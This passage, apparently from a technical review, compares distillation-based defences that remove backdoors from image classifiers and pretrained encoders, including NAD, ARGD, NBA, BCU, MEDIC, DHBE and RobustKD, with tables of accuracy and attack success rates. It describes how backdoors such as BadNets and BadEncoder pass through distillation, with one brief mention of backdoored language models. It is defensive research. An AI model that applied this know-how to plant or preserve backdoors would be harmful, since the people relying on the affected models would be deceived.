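| WRN-16-1, fine-tuned copy | none | about 81% | 81.17% | 4.48 | 4.77% |

All five new teachers removed most of the backdoor, but the student lost between 6.58 and 11.12 points of clean accuracy, compared with 4.48 points with the fine-tuned teacher. The larger loss may not be due to the difference in architecture, because the new teachers were also trained differently from the fine-tuned one and were about 17 to 20 points less accurate.

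Comparing the two WRN-16-1 teachers separates these explanations. Their architecture is the same, but the student lost 6.64 points more with the one trained from scratch. Among the teachers trained from scratch, the one that matched the student's architecture gave the worst result by almost four points, and WRN-40-2, which is much deeper than the student and twice as wide, gave the best result. If architectural distance were the main cause of the loss, the order should have been closer to the reverse.

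Teacher accuracy fits the results better. The students of the least and most accurate teachers were themselves the least and most accurate. Li and colleagues also attribute the extra loss to the low accuracy of teachers trained on so little data. The other four students were within 0.71 points of one another, too close to rank from one run each on 10,000 test images.

The fine-tuned teacher also started with the student's own weights, so its attention maps probably resembled the student's before distillation began, and matching them required less change. A teacher trained from scratch lacks this advantage, however accurate it is. The experiment did not include an independently trained teacher with about 81% accuracy, which would be needed to separate the effect of shared weights from that of accuracy.

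The experiment also covers only one attack, one dataset and one family of networks. All five teachers have the same three-group layout as the student, so their maps line up at each depth. A vision transformer would differ from WRN-16-1 far more than WRN-40-2 does.

### Other pairings of teacher and student

Li and colleagues also varied the teacher and student networks while keeping the architecture the same. The attack success rate (ASR) fell only slightly when the backdoored network taught its fine-tuned copy, but it fell sharply when both teacher and student were fine-tuned networks. A teacher trained from scratch on 5% of the data reduced average ASR by more than 80% and worked better than the fine-tuned teacher against the Trojan attack, but it considerably lowered clean accuracy.

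With more clean data, the teacher trained from scratch came closer to matching the fine-tuned teacher. When both used 20% of the training set, its student was 2.5 points less accurate than the fine-tuned teacher's student, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.15 points lower. In the BadNets test with 5% of the data, the accuracy gap was 6.64 points. More data makes a new teacher more accurate without making its weights more closely related to the student's, so the smaller gap supports teacher accuracy as the main explanation.

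Repeating the whole process five times, with each repaired network going through NAD again, did not lower the attack success rate further and sometimes raised it by about two percentage points.

### A second test of teacher architecture

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, repeated the architecture test with NAD and with their own extension of it, ARGD. NAD compares each of the student's maps with the teacher's map at the same depth. ARGD also compares how the maps at different depths relate to each other within each network. It measures the relation between maps $i$ and $j$ as

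$$E^{ij} = \big\| \Gamma_{ij}(T^i) - \Gamma_{ij}(T^j) \big\|_2$$

where $T^i$ is the attention map at depth $i$ and $\Gamma_{ij}$ resizes the two maps to a common size. The student has to reproduce the teacher's maps and these distances. A further term compares every student map with every teacher map, using weights learned during distillation.

With fine-tuned teachers, ARGD lowered average clean accuracy over six attacks by 1.28 points, from 81.66% to 80.38%, and left an ASR of 2.41%. Matching the maps alone, which is essentially NAD, lowered accuracy by 2.62 points and left an ASR of 5.70%. Adding the distances reduced the accuracy drop to 1.78 points and the ASR to 3.03%, and the final term accounted for the rest of the improvement.

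For the architecture test, Xia and colleagues used a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 and a WRN-16-1 student with 82.43% accuracy. They again trained the teachers from scratch on 5% of the data. The last row comes from their main experiment, which used a fine-tuned teacher.

| Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student after NAD | Loss (points) | Student after ARGD | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
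| WRN-10-1 | 62.31% | 60.46% | 21.97 | 70.78% | 11.65 |
| WRN-16-1 | 67.51% | 64.76% | 17.67 | 74.02% | 8.41 |
| WRN-16-2 | 68.93% | 66.63% | 15.80 | 76.11% | 6.32 |
| WRN-40-2 | 69.01% | 67.15% | 15.28 | 76.45% | 5.98 |
| WRN-16-1, fine-tuned copy | about 81% | 79.66% | 2.77 | 80.18% | 2.25 |

Student accuracy rises with teacher accuracy in every row, for both methods. From the weakest to the strongest new teacher, teacher accuracy rises by 6.70 points and NAD student accuracy by 6.69. The teacher with the student's own architecture is not the worst this time, because the shallower WRN-10-1 is less accurate. WRN-40-2 again gives the best student of the four.

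The loss of clean accuracy differs greatly between the two papers. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, students finished 13 to 16 points above their new teachers, while here NAD's students finished about two points below theirs. A stronger attention term would pull the student closer to a weak teacher, but neither paper tests whether this caused the difference. ARGD's students stayed six to nine points above the teachers NAD used here, so the accuracy lost with a weak teacher also depends on the distillation method.

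Xia and colleagues found that, with NAD, the more accurate teachers left a slightly higher ASR, from 5.96% with WRN-10-1 to 8.08% with WRN-40-2. The earlier experiment shows no such pattern. The backdoor in the second test was also weak before repair, with an ASR of only 45.94%, so the test is better evidence about clean accuracy than about how well each teacher removes a backdoor.

Neither experiment tests an accurate clean teacher of a different architecture, the case that would matter most to a defender with outside help. A defender with such a teacher could often use it instead of the suspect network. Repair would still make sense if, for example, the teacher were too large for the device that has to run the classifier.

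### Teachers cleaned in different ways

Researchers can also study teacher accuracy by keeping the architecture and original weights fixed and varying how the defender cleans the teacher. Han, Song and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* with encoders, networks that turn images into features on which other people train classifiers. They pre-trained ResNet-18 encoders on unlabeled CIFAR-10 images and used the BadEncoder attack to make the encoders' features for images with a trigger resemble those of the target class.

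They prepared four teachers from the backdoored encoder, one each by fine-tuning, fine-pruning, ANP and MOTH, which reconstructs a trigger and trains against it. They then used each teacher to repair the original encoder by NAD, with 5% of the pre-training data. To measure accuracy, they trained classifiers on top of the encoders for GTSRB, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL10 (objects in ten classes). Each cell gives the accuracy with the teacher, then with the repaired student.

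| Teacher cleaned by | GTSRB | SVHN | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 78.25% → 76.82% | 56.99% → 59.98% | 68.86% → 71.92% |
| Fine-pruning | 74.21% → 75.36% | 54.59% → 56.55% | 63.47% → 72.66% |
| ANP | 55.44% → 65.05% | 69.25% → 76.86% | 57.43% → 67.87% |
| MOTH | 52.97% → 50.18% | 62.21% → 71.01% | 63.50% → 69.51% |
| Backdoored encoder, no defence | 82.27% | 69.32% | 76.18% |

On GTSRB and SVHN, the students rank in the same order as their teachers. For example, ANP produced the best teacher and the best student on SVHN, but the second-worst of each on GTSRB. On STL10 the two rankings match less closely, though the weakest teacher still produced the weakest student. Every teacher here began with the student's weights and architecture, so these results are better evidence for the effect of teacher accuracy than the WRN experiments are.

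This relationship is not visible in the averages over the three tasks. The ANP teacher averaged 60.7% and the fine-tuned teacher 68.0%, but the ANP teacher's students averaged 69.9%, slightly more than the fine-tuned teacher's students. The high average of the ANP teacher's students comes from SVHN.

With the fine-tuned teacher, distillation lowered average accuracy by 6.4 points and reduced the ASR from 99.2% to 27.5%. On SVHN, accuracy fell by 9.34 points and the ASR was still 51.71% after distillation. NAD was therefore much less successful on these encoders than on the CIFAR-10 classifiers Li and colleagues designed it for.

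### Other forms of guidance from a teacher

NBA, a method that Ying and Wu (2023) introduced in *NBA*, uses a fine-tuned teacher but gives the student more to match than attention maps. For each layer, it computes a table of how strongly every pair of channels is active in the same places:

$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{H_l \times W_l} F^l_{ik} F^l_{jk}$$

where $k$ runs over the positions in the layer's grid. The student has to match these tables, the changes between tables at neighbouring depths, and the teacher's output probabilities. Each table has one row and one column per channel, so this comparison requires networks of the same width. NBA in this form couldn't use WRN-16-2 or WRN-40-2 to teach WRN-16-1, although both worked well as teachers with NAD.

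During repair, NBA also changes each clean image slightly so that the student misclassifies it, to try to activate the backdoor. It then trains the student to respond to the changed image as the teacher responds to the original. With the complete method, average accuracy after repair was 81.14% and ASR was 1.52%. Without the changed images, accuracy was 83.91% and ASR was 2.55%. Replacing them with images that carried the real trigger gave an accuracy of 80.89% and an ASR of 1.38%, so knowing the trigger would have helped very little.

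The backdoored models averaged 81.08% before repair, so NBA appears to remove backdoors without lowering average accuracy. Accuracy rose by 2.35 points on the one GTSRB model but fell by an average of 0.40 points on the five CIFAR-10 models, including a loss of 2.23 points against the Blended attack. The gain without changed images also suggests that the original models had room to improve for reasons unrelated to their backdoors.

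In *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025), the teacher and student improve each other. The defender controls training and has a poisoned dataset and a small clean one. The defender first trains a network normally on the poisoned dataset, which gives it a backdoor. A second network then learns from the first one's output probabilities, excluding the class each image is labeled with. If a poisoned frog is labeled "airplane", the first network assigns most of its probability to "airplane", but much of the remainder often goes to "frog". Dropping "airplane" and rescaling the rest therefore gives the second network a more accurate label.

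On CIFAR-10, this step lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 94.43% to 78.31% and clean accuracy by 1.49 points. The two networks then train together on the clean set. The second learns from the first's output probabilities, while the first learns to match the second's internal activations. Huo and Wolter found that with a fixed teacher, the student inherited either high accuracy and a high ASR or low accuracy and a low ASR, depending on which network was the teacher. Training the two networks together gave high accuracy and a low ASR.

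The table compares the later methods with NAD as each paper tested it, always with 5% clean data.

| Method and dataset | Accuracy before | Loss (points) | ASR after | NAD: loss | NAD: ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGD, CIFAR-10 | 81.66% | 1.28 | 2.41% | 2.62 | 5.70% |
| NBA, mostly CIFAR-10 | 81.08% | −0.06 | 1.52% | 0.91 | 4.68% |
| NT-ML, CIFAR-10 | 91.12% | 3.10 | 3.30% | 4.22 | 11.97% |
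| NT-ML, GTSRB | 96.98% | 0.37 | 3.79% | 0.02 | 25.06% |
| NT-ML, CIFAR-100 | 71.57% | 5.27 | 3.88% | 10.76 | 3.34% |

On CIFAR-100, NT-ML lost about half as much accuracy as NAD, with a similar attack success rate. On GTSRB, NAD lost almost no accuracy, but a quarter of attacks still succeeded. On CIFAR-10, NT-ML lost more accuracy than ARGD and NBA, but its ResNet-18 models started about ten points higher and finished at 88.02%, well above the others.

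A teacher can also be deliberately weak. *Learning from Distinction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a low-capacity network to guide a student that trains on poisoned data, adjusting the weights in the student's training as it proceeds. The paper reports accuracy losses of less than 1 point on CIFAR-10, 3 points on GTSRB and 1 point on a subset of ImageNet, with ASRs of 0.67%, 6.14% and 1.42%. Because this method acts during training, its results don't show that a weak teacher can safely repair a finished model. Researchers have also used a small clean language model as the teacher for a much larger backdoored one.

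## Training a new student from a backdoored teacher

A defender can also use the backdoored network as the teacher and train a new student to imitate it on clean images. The teacher was trained on the full training set, so its outputs carry more information than a small trusted set does, and the defender doesn't need labels. Because the clean images don't contain the trigger, the student isn't trained on the teacher's response to it. Ideally, the student learns the teacher's ordinary behaviour without its backdoor.

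A student distilled from a backdoored teacher can avoid the backdoor completely if it is trained on enough clean images. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (*Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, 2023) gave ten CIFAR-10 teachers different backdoors and distilled each teacher into a student using 10,000 clean images. None of the backdoors passed to the students.

Most defenders have far fewer images, so the student's starting weights matter. A student that starts as an exact copy of the teacher already matches its output on every image, so the distillation loss is zero and training changes nothing. The student keeps both the accuracy and the backdoor. A student with random weights starts without a backdoor but has to learn everything from the available images. In the NAD experiments, networks trained from scratch on 5% of CIFAR-10 reached only 61 to 69% accuracy. Distillation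 can improve on that, but the gap to the teacher's accuracy is large.

### Re-initialising part of the network

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) starts between these extremes. Its method, BCU, copies the backdoored ResNet-18 and replaces some of the copy's weights with random ones. It replaces 1% of the weights in the first convolutional layer and the first two blocks, 3% in the next two blocks, 9% in the next two, 27% in the last two and 10% in the final classification layer. The later blocks are much larger, so this comes to about 20% of all weights.

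The student then learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. If $z_k$ is a network's score for class $k$, its softened probability is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where a higher temperature $T$ spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^t \,\|\, p^s) = \sum_k p^t_k \log \frac{p^t_k}{p^s_k}$$

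with $t$ for the teacher and $s$ for the student. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

The table gives averages over six attacks on CIFAR-10, with 14 models per attack. The backdoored models started with a clean accuracy of 92.74% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.18%.

| Weights replaced | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Loss (points) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
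| mostly in later layers (BCU) | 2,500 from CIFAR-10 | 91.59% | 1.15 | 3.74% |
| same share in every layer | 2,500 from CIFAR-10 | 91.39% | 1.35 | 3.87% |
| mostly in early layers | 2,500 from CIFAR-10 | 86.30% | 6.44 | 2.11% |
| mostly in later layers | 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | 92.11% | 0.63 | 4.87% |
| mostly in later layers | 2,500 from Tiny ImageNet | 91.06% | 1.68 | 15.32% |
| mostly in later layers | 20,000 varied ImageNet photos | 91.99% | 0.75 | 9.71% |
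| mostly in later layers | 2,500 traffic signs | 82.59% | 10.15 | 17.99% |

The first three rows replace about the same number of weights, so their results differ because of where those weights are. Replacing many early weights lowered clean accuracy by another five points and ASR by less than two points. Pang and colleagues explain that early layers detect simple visual features, which the student can't easily relearn from the teacher's outputs alone. Replacing more weights in the later layers gave about the same results as spreading the replacements evenly.

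Training the student on unrelated photographs preserved accuracy better than it removed backdoors. With Tiny ImageNet photos, students lost an average of 1.68 points of accuracy, but 61.75% of Blended attacks still succeeded. A defender who checked only these students' accuracy would have no reason to suspect a problem. With traffic signs, 83.89% of WaNet attacks still succeeded.

Because the student learns without labels, it also tends to repeat the teacher's mistakes. On GTSRB, BCU lowered average accuracy from 97.91% to 97.05%, while fine-tuning and four other methods that used labels raised it to between 99.68% and 99.83%. But most of those methods left much more of the backdoor in place. ASR was still 54.87% after fine-tuning, compared with 0.54% after BCU.

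A strong backdoor can survive even when the student learns from images in the teacher's own training dataset. With BadNets at 20% poisoning on CIFAR-10, BCU's students matched their teachers' accuracy of 88.6% but had an ASR of 19.3%. Pang and colleagues suggest that this much poisoning biases the teacher towards the target class in general, and that the student learns this bias from clean images.

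### Cloning neuron by neuron

Xu, Tao and colleagues, in *MEDIC*, replace all the weights with random ones and make up for it with much more detailed guidance. The student, which they call a clone, has exactly the teacher's structure, so every neuron in the teacher has a counterpart in the clone. Besides learning the correct labels, the clone has to reproduce the activations of individual neurons:

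$$L_{\text{clone}} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_i w_i(x) \left( \frac{f^*_i(x) - f_i(x)}{\sigma_i} \right)^2$$

Here $f^*_i(x)$ and $f_i(x)$ are the activations of neuron $i$ in the teacher and the clone for image $x$, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the teacher's activation, and $w_i(x)$ is the neuron's importance for that image.

Copying every neuron equally would copy much of the backdoor too. MEDIC therefore scores each neuron on how unusual its activation is and how strongly it affects the classification, and sets $w_i$ to the square root of the two scores' product. A neuron with scores of 0.64 and 0.01, for example, gets a weight of 0.08. A neuron used for both the trigger and a real class can still be copied for images where it helps identify the real class, whereas pruning would remove it. Without these weights, average ASR fell only to 36%.

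Xu, Tao and colleagues argue that cloning removes backdoors more reliably than fine-tuning because the clone never contains the attacker's weights. Suppose, for example, that a network computes $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$ and outputs "frog" if the result is positive and "airplane" if it is negative. On clean frogs, $z_1$ lies between 0.1 and 1 and $z_2$ between 0 and 0.1. The trigger raises $z_2$ to 2. With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -0.9$, a frog with $z_1 = 0.5$ and $z_2 = 0.05$ scores 0.455, which is correct, but with the trigger it scores −1.3 and the network outputs "airplane".

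Xu, Tao and colleagues prove that cloning removes a simplified type of backdoor and that fine-tuning may not. The gradient for $w_2$ is proportional to $z_2$, which is tiny on clean images, so fine-tuning may leave $w_2$ well below zero. A clone starts with $w_2$ near zero, and the clean labels push it slightly upwards, so the trigger can't make the clone classify a frog as an airplane. This holds only if the pressure to copy the teacher is weak enough.

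They also explain why a clone can learn from few images. Their upper bound on a student's extra clean error includes a term for how freely the student can differ from the teacher, and matching internal neurons as well as outputs can make this term smaller. A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, but in experiments with 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data, cloning lost a negligible amount of accuracy, while distillation from outputs alone lost noticeably more.

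In tests of nine attacks, MEDIC reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 8.5% on average and lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points. The table compares it with fine-tuning on four CIFAR-10 attacks, using 5% of the training data. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Attack | Before | Fine-tuning | MEDIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.9 / 100.0 | 83.1 / 3.2 | 84.2 / 3.6 |
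| WaNet | 86.2 / 96.5 | 84.5 / 13.2 | 85.2 / 3.7 |
| SIG | 86.9 / 94.5 | 85.0 / 68.3 | 84.4 / 1.5 |
| Clean-label patch | 88.5 / 100.0 | 85.2 / 89.2 | 85.3 / 16.8 |

The accuracies are similar partly because Xu, Tao and colleagues adjusted how strictly MEDIC selects important neurons until its accuracy was comparable to that of the other methods. The two-point loss therefore reflects their choice of setting, and the useful comparison is the ASR at that accuracy. MEDIC has a large advantage against SIG and the clean-label attack but none against BadNets, which fine-tuning already removes.

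### Distillation without real images

Defenders who have no suitable images can use data-free distillation, which trains the student on generated or unrelated images, but this can pass the backdoor to the student. Hong and colleagues tested three data-free methods on ten teachers whose backdoors had not survived distillation with clean CIFAR-10 images. Each method passed on three to eight of the ten backdoors with an ASR above 90%.

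Two of the methods generate images on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ, because the student can learn most from those images. If only the teacher has a backdoor, their outputs also differ on images containing the trigger, so the generator can produce something like the trigger and the student can learn the backdoor from it. The third method cuts its training images out of a single unrelated picture, so the teacher has no influence on them. Backdoors still passed to the student, which means that the teacher's outputs on unusual images can be enough to transfer a backdoor. BCU's results with Tiny ImageNet and traffic signs fit this explanation.

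Hong and colleagues propose a defence for each problem. The first reduces the influence of images that the teacher still classifies the same way after its later channels are shuffled, since a trigger tends to depend on only a few channels. The second, used later in training, searches for one pattern that greatly changes the student's predictions on many images and trains the student to ignore it, much as I-BAU does.

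Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, build the suppression into distillation from the start. One generator produces images $x$ on which teacher $\mathcal{T}$ and student $\mathcal{S}$ disagree, and another produces small patches $p$ that change the student's answers. The student is trained to minimise

$$\| \mathcal{T}(x) - \mathcal{S}(x) \|_1 + \lambda\, \| \mathcal{S}(x) - \mathcal{S}(x+p) \|_1$$

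with $\lambda = 0.1$. The first term preserves the teacher's behaviour, and the second makes the student insensitive to small patches.

DHBE's student starts as a full copy of the backdoored network, so it doesn't rely on distance from the teacher to remove the backdoor. In nine tests on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell from 94.95% to 94.27%, and average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 87.31% to 1.59%. In a separate test with many triggers, data-free distillation without the second term left an average ASR of 50%, and up to 98% for some triggers.

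The accuracy loss was larger on harder datasets. DHBE lost 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 with a 3×3-pixel trigger and 2.1 with a 5×5-pixel trigger. On Mini-ImageNet, a small set of ImageNet classes, it lost 2.0 and 4.2 points. A method given the target class and 1,000 clean images lost only 0.6 and 0.2 points on Mini-ImageNet, so the lack of this information and data increases the accuracy loss.

Yan and colleagues also pasted several copies of the BadNets trigger into each image. With nine copies, average ASR rose from 3.57% to 62.24% for NAD, but only from 0.05% to 1.20% for DHBE. NAD had therefore weakened the backdoor without removing it, and a stronger trigger could still activate it. However, DHBE's good results apply to small patches, and Yan and colleagues describe it as a method for patch backdoors.

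### How the starting weights affect the result

In their study of pre-trained encoders, Han and colleagues compared three starting points for the student: the poisoned encoder, an encoder with random weights, and an encoder they had first trained on the small clean set ("warm-up training"). All three had the teacher's architecture. The teachers, again repaired copies of the poisoned encoder, still had part of the backdoor.

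The table shows averages over two attacks and three classification tasks. Before repair, the encoders had an average accuracy of 74.4% and an ASR of 80.6%. The middle columns average over all four ways of repairing the teacher, and the last two columns cover only fine-tuned teachers.

| Student's starting weights | Accuracy, all teachers | ASR, all teachers | Accuracy, fine-tuned teacher | ASR, fine-tuned teacher |
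|---|---|---|---|---|
| poisoned encoder | 68.1% | 19.5% | 70.1% | 18.4% |
| warm-up training | 68.6% | 13.2% | 69.5% | 12.1% |
| random | 63.3% | 12.8% | 69.9% | 11.7% |

Students that started with random weights lost an average of 11.0 points of accuracy across all teachers, compared with 5.8 for those given warm-up training and 6.2 for those that started as the poisoned encoder. Most of the extra loss came from poor teachers on one task, GTSRB. When the teacher's own accuracy on that task was 53%, the student that started as the poisoned encoder reached 50%, but the one with random weights reached only 19%. With a fine-tuned teacher, the three students finished within a point of one another, so a student's existing knowledge helps mainly when the teacher is poor.

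The dilemma is clearer on STL10 with the BadEncoder attack and a fine-tuned teacher. A student that started from the poisoned encoder reached 71.9% accuracy with an ASR of 24.4%, while one that started from random weights reached 69.1% with an ASR of 11.9%. Han and colleagues include images of the target class when measuring ASR, so a rate of around 10% is expected even without a backdoor. The random start therefore removed nearly all of the backdoor, but its accuracy was about three points lower.

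### Students with a different architecture

A student whose architecture differs from the teacher's can't copy the teacher's weights, but it can still learn the backdoor. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests this with two attacks. CKD targets distillation, and LBA targets transfer learning, in which a user adapts a trained network to a new task. The paper compares ordinary feature distillation, in which the student imitates the teacher's internal features, with its own method, RobustKD.

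RobustKD is based on the observation that features vary more in backdoored networks than in clean ones, typically by at least 30%. It adds a learned correction to the teacher's features that reduces this variation while keeping the features useful for classification. The student then imitates the corrected features. The published algorithm monitors the attack success rate while tuning the correction, which a defender without the trigger couldn't do.

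The table gives their CIFAR-100 results. Each pair is the student's clean accuracy and ASR.

| Teacher → student | Student's weights (millions) | Teacher accuracy | CKD: ordinary | CKD: RobustKD | LBA: ordinary | LBA: RobustKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 → WRN-16-4 | 2.77 | 78.82 | 79.44 / 96.13 | 78.36 / 13.32 | 80.17 / 74.58 | 78.95 / 1.61 |
| WRN-28-4 → WRN-28-2 | 1.47 | 78.68 | 78.28 / 94.05 | 76.02 / 10.94 | 77.64 / 80.13 | 76.17 / 3.56 |
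| WRN-28-4 → WRN-16-2 | 0.70 | 80.72 | 78.23 / 90.17 | 74.57 / 4.32 | 78.62 / 80.46 | 76.25 / 2.67 |
| WRN-28-4 → ResNet-56 | 0.86 | 80.72 | 78.31 / 93.58 | 74.26 / 3.31 | 79.64 / 72.84 | 75.96 / 0.72 |
| Pyramid-200 → WRN-28-4 | 5.87 | 83.45 | 83.47 / 95.68 | 81.42 / 10.54 | 84.51 / 76.42 | 81.02 / 5.69 |
| Pyramid-200 → Pyramid-110 | 3.91 | 83.45 | 83.42 / 92.38 | 81.63 / 8.46 | 82.46 / 77.83 | 80.45 / 7.15 |

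Chen, Zhao and colleagues emphasise that students similar to their teacher, such as WRN-16-4 and WRN-28-2, kept most of the backdoor under ordinary distillation, but so did all the students with less similar architectures. With CKD, the ASR was 94.05% for WRN-28-2 and 93.58% for ResNet-56, which belongs to a different family from its teacher.

With RobustKD, the two similar students had the highest ASRs against CKD, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute to these students learning more easily from the teacher. Student size explains the results at least as well. The two smallest students had the lowest ASRs, although only one of them shares the teacher's family, and the large WRN-28-4 had an ASR of 10.54% after learning from a Pyramid network. Neither pattern is clear in the LBA results. Small differences are weak evidence here anyway, because the paper reports both 90.17% and 96.14%, in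 different tables, for ordinary distillation of CKD into WRN-16-2.

Accuracy also depended more on network size than on architecture family. ResNet-56 and WRN-16-2 have similar numbers of weights, and their accuracies after ordinary distillation of the CKD teacher differed by 0.08 points. The WRN and Pyramid students of Pyramid-200 differed by 0.05 points. RobustKD lowered accuracy by a further 3.7 to 4.1 points in the two smallest students and by 1.1 to 2.3 points in the others. Comparing each student with its teacher would mix this loss with the effect of shrinking the network.

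On Flower-17, a set of flower photographs, architecture may have mattered more. After ordinary distillation of the CKD teacher, the Pyramid student was 95.47% accurate and the WRN student, though larger, was 90.45% accurate. But the test set has only about 170 images, so the gap is eight or nine photographs. On ImageNet-1K, the two students were almost equally accurate, at about 84%. RobustKD lowered their accuracy by 2.0 and 2.6 points and reduced ASR from around 54% to between 7% and 8.5%.

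Whether a student inherited the backdoor depended far more on the attack than on the choice of student. A third attack, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues left out of their main tests, had an ASR of 21 to 24% across four teacher-student pairs after ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100. None of the ten backdoors that Hong and colleagues tested survived distillation on clean images.
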